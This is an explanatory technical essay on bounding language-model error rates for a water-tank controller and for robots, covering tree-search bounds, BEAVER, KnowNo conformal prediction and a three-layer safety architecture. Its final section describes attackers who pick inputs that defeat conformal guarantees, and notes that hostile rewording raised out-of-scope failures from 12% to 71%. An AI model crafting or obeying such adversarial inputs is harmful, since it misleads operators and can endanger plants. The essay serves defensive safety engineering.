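For a fixed prompt, a model's possible outputs form a tree that starts from the empty output. Each branch adds a token with the probability that the softmax gives it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that output, and adding up the probabilities of all forbidden outputs gives the exact chance that the model produces one. This sum is infeasible for long outputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^601 outputs of 128 tokens.

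A partly explored tree still puts limits on the model's error rate. Suppose the tank's model must state the expected demand in a word or two, and an engineer who knows the operator meant "low" marks each answer.

| Answer explored | Probability | Mark | Limits on the chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 to 1 |
| "low" | 0.88 | Right | 0 to 0.12 |
| "high" | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.05 to 0.12 |
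| "not high" | 0.04 | Right | 0.05 to 0.08 |

The remaining 0.03 belongs to answers that nobody has examined. Unlike the result of a sampling test, these limits do not depend on chance.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (July 2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues explore the branches most likely to lead to harm.

1. An unrestricted language model supplies 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. The program averages the tested model's internal activations over each group and takes the difference as a direction associated with harm.
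2. Each partial output gets a score that depends on its probability and on how closely its activations match that direction.
3. The program extends the highest-scoring partial output by its most probable next tokens, 10 or 20 in the tests. A checker, such as a list of forbidden words, examines each result.
4. If the checker flags an output, the program adds its probability to a running total and leaves that branch. The method assumes that an output stays harmful whatever follows.
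5. After using half its budget, the program spends the rest on completing promising outputs with the most probable token at each step.

The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only harmful outputs that the program has found. If the direction in step 1 is useless, the total will be small but still a valid lower bound.

The experiments used small open models, including Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, and prompts that asked for dangerous or criminal information. With 1,000 generated tokens per run, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The search found some in nearly every run, with total probabilities from about 10^-34 to 10^-6. In one test, it found that an odd token led the model to give a harmful answer. The token was always among the ten most probable but was rarely chosen.

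A lower limit like this on the error rate can prove that a model is able to fail, but a plant owner needs an upper limit. Nazeri and colleagues obtain the upper limit by sampling, and 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 10 to 100 complete answers. In one run, the lower limit was 0.00006% and the upper limit was 4.9%, more than 80,000 times higher.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets both limits from the tree with a program that always extends the most probable unfinished output. The paper proves that no other order can resolve every output above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the network. It calls a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable answer is at least 90%, and risky if it is lower. The prompt stays unclassified if the limits lie on either side of 90%.

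Researchers tested the program on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, looking for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, with answers limited to 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes on the two longer tasks. The program certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget on toxic language, but only 1.2 times as many on insecure code. Many prompts remained undecided. For the smallest model on toxic language, 142 prompts were safe, 54 were risky and 104 were undecided. On average, that model's chance of giving an acceptable answer was between 68% and 91%.

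Those limits are much too wide for a plant, and longer answers make the search require more computation. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out many hosted models, and its results apply only to sampling at temperature 1. At temperature zero there is nothing to add up, because a repeatable model has only one output for each prompt.

Error rates are even harder to bound for models that reason before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each prompt and bounded the final answer separately for each chain. Even when a chain had drafted secure code, the final answer was risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. An operator who reads sensible reasoning about a note therefore can't assume that the command will match it.

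### One prompt at a time

The tank's valve command is a single token, so one run of the network gives the exact probability of each of the five positions, without a search. With the scores in the first section, position 4 has a probability of 0.234. This figure applies only to one level reading and one set of notes. A minute later the level has changed by a few centimetres, and the old probability puts no limit on the new one.

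The tree is more useful for testing stored notes. An engineer can collect awkward notes, have a person mark the most probable readings of each, and count the rest as unresolved. This can expose a rare misreading that ten samples would miss.

The engineer has to treat the stored notes as a random sample to draw conclusions about future ones. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with prompts that combined ordinary requests with hostile instructions, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations in their privacy test were risky for each of the five models. They counted open prompts as not risky, which is cautious when the aim is to prove danger. An owner who wants to prove safety has to count them as failures. For the smallest model on toxic language, this would raise the failure rate in the sample from 18% to 53%.

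### Robots that ask for help

Another approach is to control how often the model acts on a wrong reading, given that it will sometimes be unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In its example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the software reads the probability of each answer letter and discards the improbable options. If one option is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

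The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. For an error level α, the rule is as follows.

1. Collect n past cases and label the right answer in each.
2. Give each case the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
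4. In a new case, keep every answer whose own 1 − p is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the tank's owner has 99 labelled notes and wants an error level of 5%, so k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.85, the software keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.15. For the note about tank B, the model gives "normal demand" 0.70, "high" 0.22 and "low" 0.08. The first two readings remain, so the software asks the operator.

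The proof uses the rank of the new case's score among the old scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The probability that it is among the k lowest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some letters, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

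### Why 0.1% needs 999 cases

If k comes out larger than n, there is no k-th score. The threshold is then infinite, as Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, set out, so every answer stays in the set and the robot always asks. To avoid this, (n + 1)(1 − α) must be at most n, which means

n ≥ (1 − α)/α

For α = 0.001, the minimum is 999 cases. With 998, k would be 999 and the rule would fail. If the tank's operators write two notes a day, collecting 999 takes over 16 months.

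Even then, the threshold is the worst of the 999 scores, so one mislabelled note could make the software ask almost every time. The 0.1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. A single set of 999 has a 37% chance of giving a true error rate above 0.1%, since 0.999^999 is 0.37. To be 95% confident that a particular set keeps the rate within 0.1%, the owner needs 2,995 cases, the same number as in a test with no failures. Ren and colleagues made this kind of correction with 400 cases and 99% confidence, for much less demanding targets.

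| Task on a real robot | Target | Right plan | Finished task | Asked for help | Finished without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen jobs in one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of jobs | 51% |

The kitchen robot met its target for choosing a plan but often failed to carry the plan out, and the guarantee does not cover those failures. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer the robot's questions correctly. If people were wrong one time in ten, and the robot asked for help on 67% of jobs, their mistakes would add nearly 7 percentage points to the failure rate.

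### An average over similar cases

A 1% error level applies to all notes taken together, so the model can be wrong more often on some kinds of note. Suppose outside contractors write 2% of the notes. The model could misread 45% of theirs and 0.1% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be about 1%. If the contractors then take over the night shift and write more of the notes, the overall rate rises, as the tank's does in a wet season.

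The errors can also concentrate in the cases where nobody checks. If a robot has a 5% error level and asks for help 80% of the time, all the errors could fall in the 20% of cases where it acts alone. One in four of its unsupervised actions would then be wrong.

Calibration needs extra care in tasks with several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Feliren and colleagues studied four models that choose a simulated robot's route from written directions. On one benchmark, they treated every step as a separate calibration case and aimed for sets that contained the right step 90% of the time, but the sets did so only 85% to 89% of the time. The remedy, which KnowNo also uses, is to score each route once, by its worst step, so that the threshold covers the whole route.

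When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings that the models had not seen in training, this coverage fell short in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The sets also grew, with one model's average set going from 2.6 possible steps to 6.7 at the 90% target.

Without help, the same model completed 71.2% of routes. With help only when more than 15 next steps were plausible, which was 6.4% of the time, it completed 76.9%. With help whenever more than one was plausible, which was 68.7% of the time, it completed 98.8%. The help came from a simulator that always gave the right step. Feliren and colleagues note that help changes the later part of the route, so their coverage figures cannot be used to certify the assisted runs.

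Later systems try to reduce the number of questions or make them more useful. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, describes them in words and adds "none of the above". If only that option remains, the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement, and the system learns from the correction. They used 80 calibration cases for a target of 85%, and recalibrate after each round of learning because it changes the robot's behaviour. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would actually do.

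*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets, which reduced requests for help. Such training has to come before calibration, because a threshold is valid only for the version of the model it was calibrated on. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal sets to the movements of a robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar place.

The same rule could supply the limit on the model's error that Du and Chan's stability template requires. An expert would choose the right target level in each of 999 past situations, and the score would be the distance between the expert's target and the model's. The largest distance would be the limit, and the model's error would exceed it in at most 0.1% of similar situations on average. Du and Chan list conformal prediction among the available safety tools.

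### From one decision to a year

A low error rate per decision can still mean frequent errors. The formula for a test with no failures also gives the chance of at least one error in n independent decisions, each wrong with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The tank's model makes 1,440 decisions a day.

| Error rate per decision | Days with at least one error | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 76% | 526 |
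| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 53 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4% | 5.3 |
| 7 in a million | 1.0% | 3.7 |

To keep the daily risk at 1%, the owner needs an error rate of about 7 in a million. A conformal threshold at that level would need about 143,000 labelled cases.

Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n decisions is never more than n × p, where p is the error rate per decision. An error rate of 0.01/1,440, or about 6.9 in a million, is therefore always low enough to keep the chance of any error in a day's 1,440 decisions to 1% or less. Dependence does affect how errors are spread across days. If the model misreads a note that stays in force all day, all 1,440 decisions may be wrong. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could then mean that every decision is wrong on one day in 1,000, instead of an error on most days.

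The easiest improvement is for the model to make fewer decisions. It could read each note once, when the operator writes it, and store its reading as "low", "normal" or "high" demand. A conventional controller would use that value every minute. With two notes a day, a 1% daily risk allows an error rate of 0.5% per note, which needs 199 calibration cases instead of 143,000. An error would last until somebody corrected it, so the display should show the stored reading beside the original note.

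### The case for three layers

Some researchers want to combine probabilities like these into a figure for a whole system. In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a three-layer architecture.

| Layer | Question | When it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan match the request and the rules? | Before the robot looks at its surroundings |
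| Operational | Are conditions within those for which engineers certified the robot? | After it has looked, before it moves |
| Functional | Do its movements stay within physical limits? | While it moves |

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. The chance that all three hold is then

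P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

For a robot that visits residents in a care home, the illustrative values are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.857. If the operational and functional probabilities are known only separately, as 0.90 and 0.92, the chance is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. Neither formula requires the layers to fail independently.

The arithmetic elsewhere in the example is unreliable. The paper presents one formula as a lower bound, but it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 from the paper's exact formula. It is an upper bound, because it adds back the cases in which two layers fail together without subtracting those in which all three do. The paper also describes a product of 0.857 as exact, but this exceeds both figures, so the assumed probabilities contradict each other. Even if 0.857 were the correct probability of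 a safe visit, the robot would have a 79% chance of at least one unsafe visit in ten, assuming visits were independent.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that any adequate design needs these three stages, because the information for each question arrives at a different time. A check on the plan can't detect a resident who will step into the corridor ten minutes later. That is a good reason to keep checking during the task, but their proof that all three stages are necessary relies on stronger premises. They exclude worst-case limits on the surroundings because these would block nearly all useful work, and worst-case limits on movement because these are "too conservative for practical deployment".

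The tank is a counterexample to those premises. Its inequality assumes the worst case, a shut outlet, and still allows the plant to supply water. The proof is complete before start-up. At run time, one check on the level and the valve covers both present conditions and the water's future movement, so separate operational and functional stages are unnecessary.

The conclusion is also hard to refute, because Bensalem and colleagues count any single component that answers all three questions successfully as a hidden version of the three layers. They concede that certification in one layer is not logically impossible. Three layers are a reasonable design for a care robot, where understanding the request, recognising the surroundings and limiting force are different jobs, but not every machine needs three layers.

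The probabilities must also be estimated, and Bensalem and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to do this from an agent's records, in which each step depends on earlier ones. If the same language model works in several layers, one misunderstanding can make them all fail, and changing the model means estimating the probabilities for every layer again. Where a worst-case proof is available, as for the tank's upper limit, it is better to use it and keep the probabilities for the reading of notes.

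### When an attacker chooses the input

An average error rate weights each input by how often it occurs, and an attacker changes those weights. If the tank's model misreads 7 notes in a million, an operator writing in good faith will almost never produce one of them, but an attacker can find one and send it every day. The measured rate then no longer applies, because it was measured on notes from a different source.

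Conformal prediction fails under attack for the same reason. Its proof assumes that the new case is as likely as any calibration case to have a given rank, but an attacker looks for a case with an extreme rank. The most useful case for the attacker makes the model confident in a single wrong reading, so the software does not request help. A bound for one fixed prompt remains true under attack, but it does not cover the different prompt that the attacker will send.

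Adding known attacks to the calibration cases helps only against attacks that resemble them. Rewording alone can have a large effect. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted subject, a figure that rose to 71% after hostile rewording.

The tank's owner can restrict who may write notes and keep text from outside the plant out of the prompt. For text that still gets through, the protection has to hold however the model interprets it. The filter already prevents the model from causing an overflow. A second rule could hand the valve to the conventional controller whenever the level falls below, say, 1.5 m. A false note about low demand then could not run the tank dry, as long as the inlet could keep up with demand.
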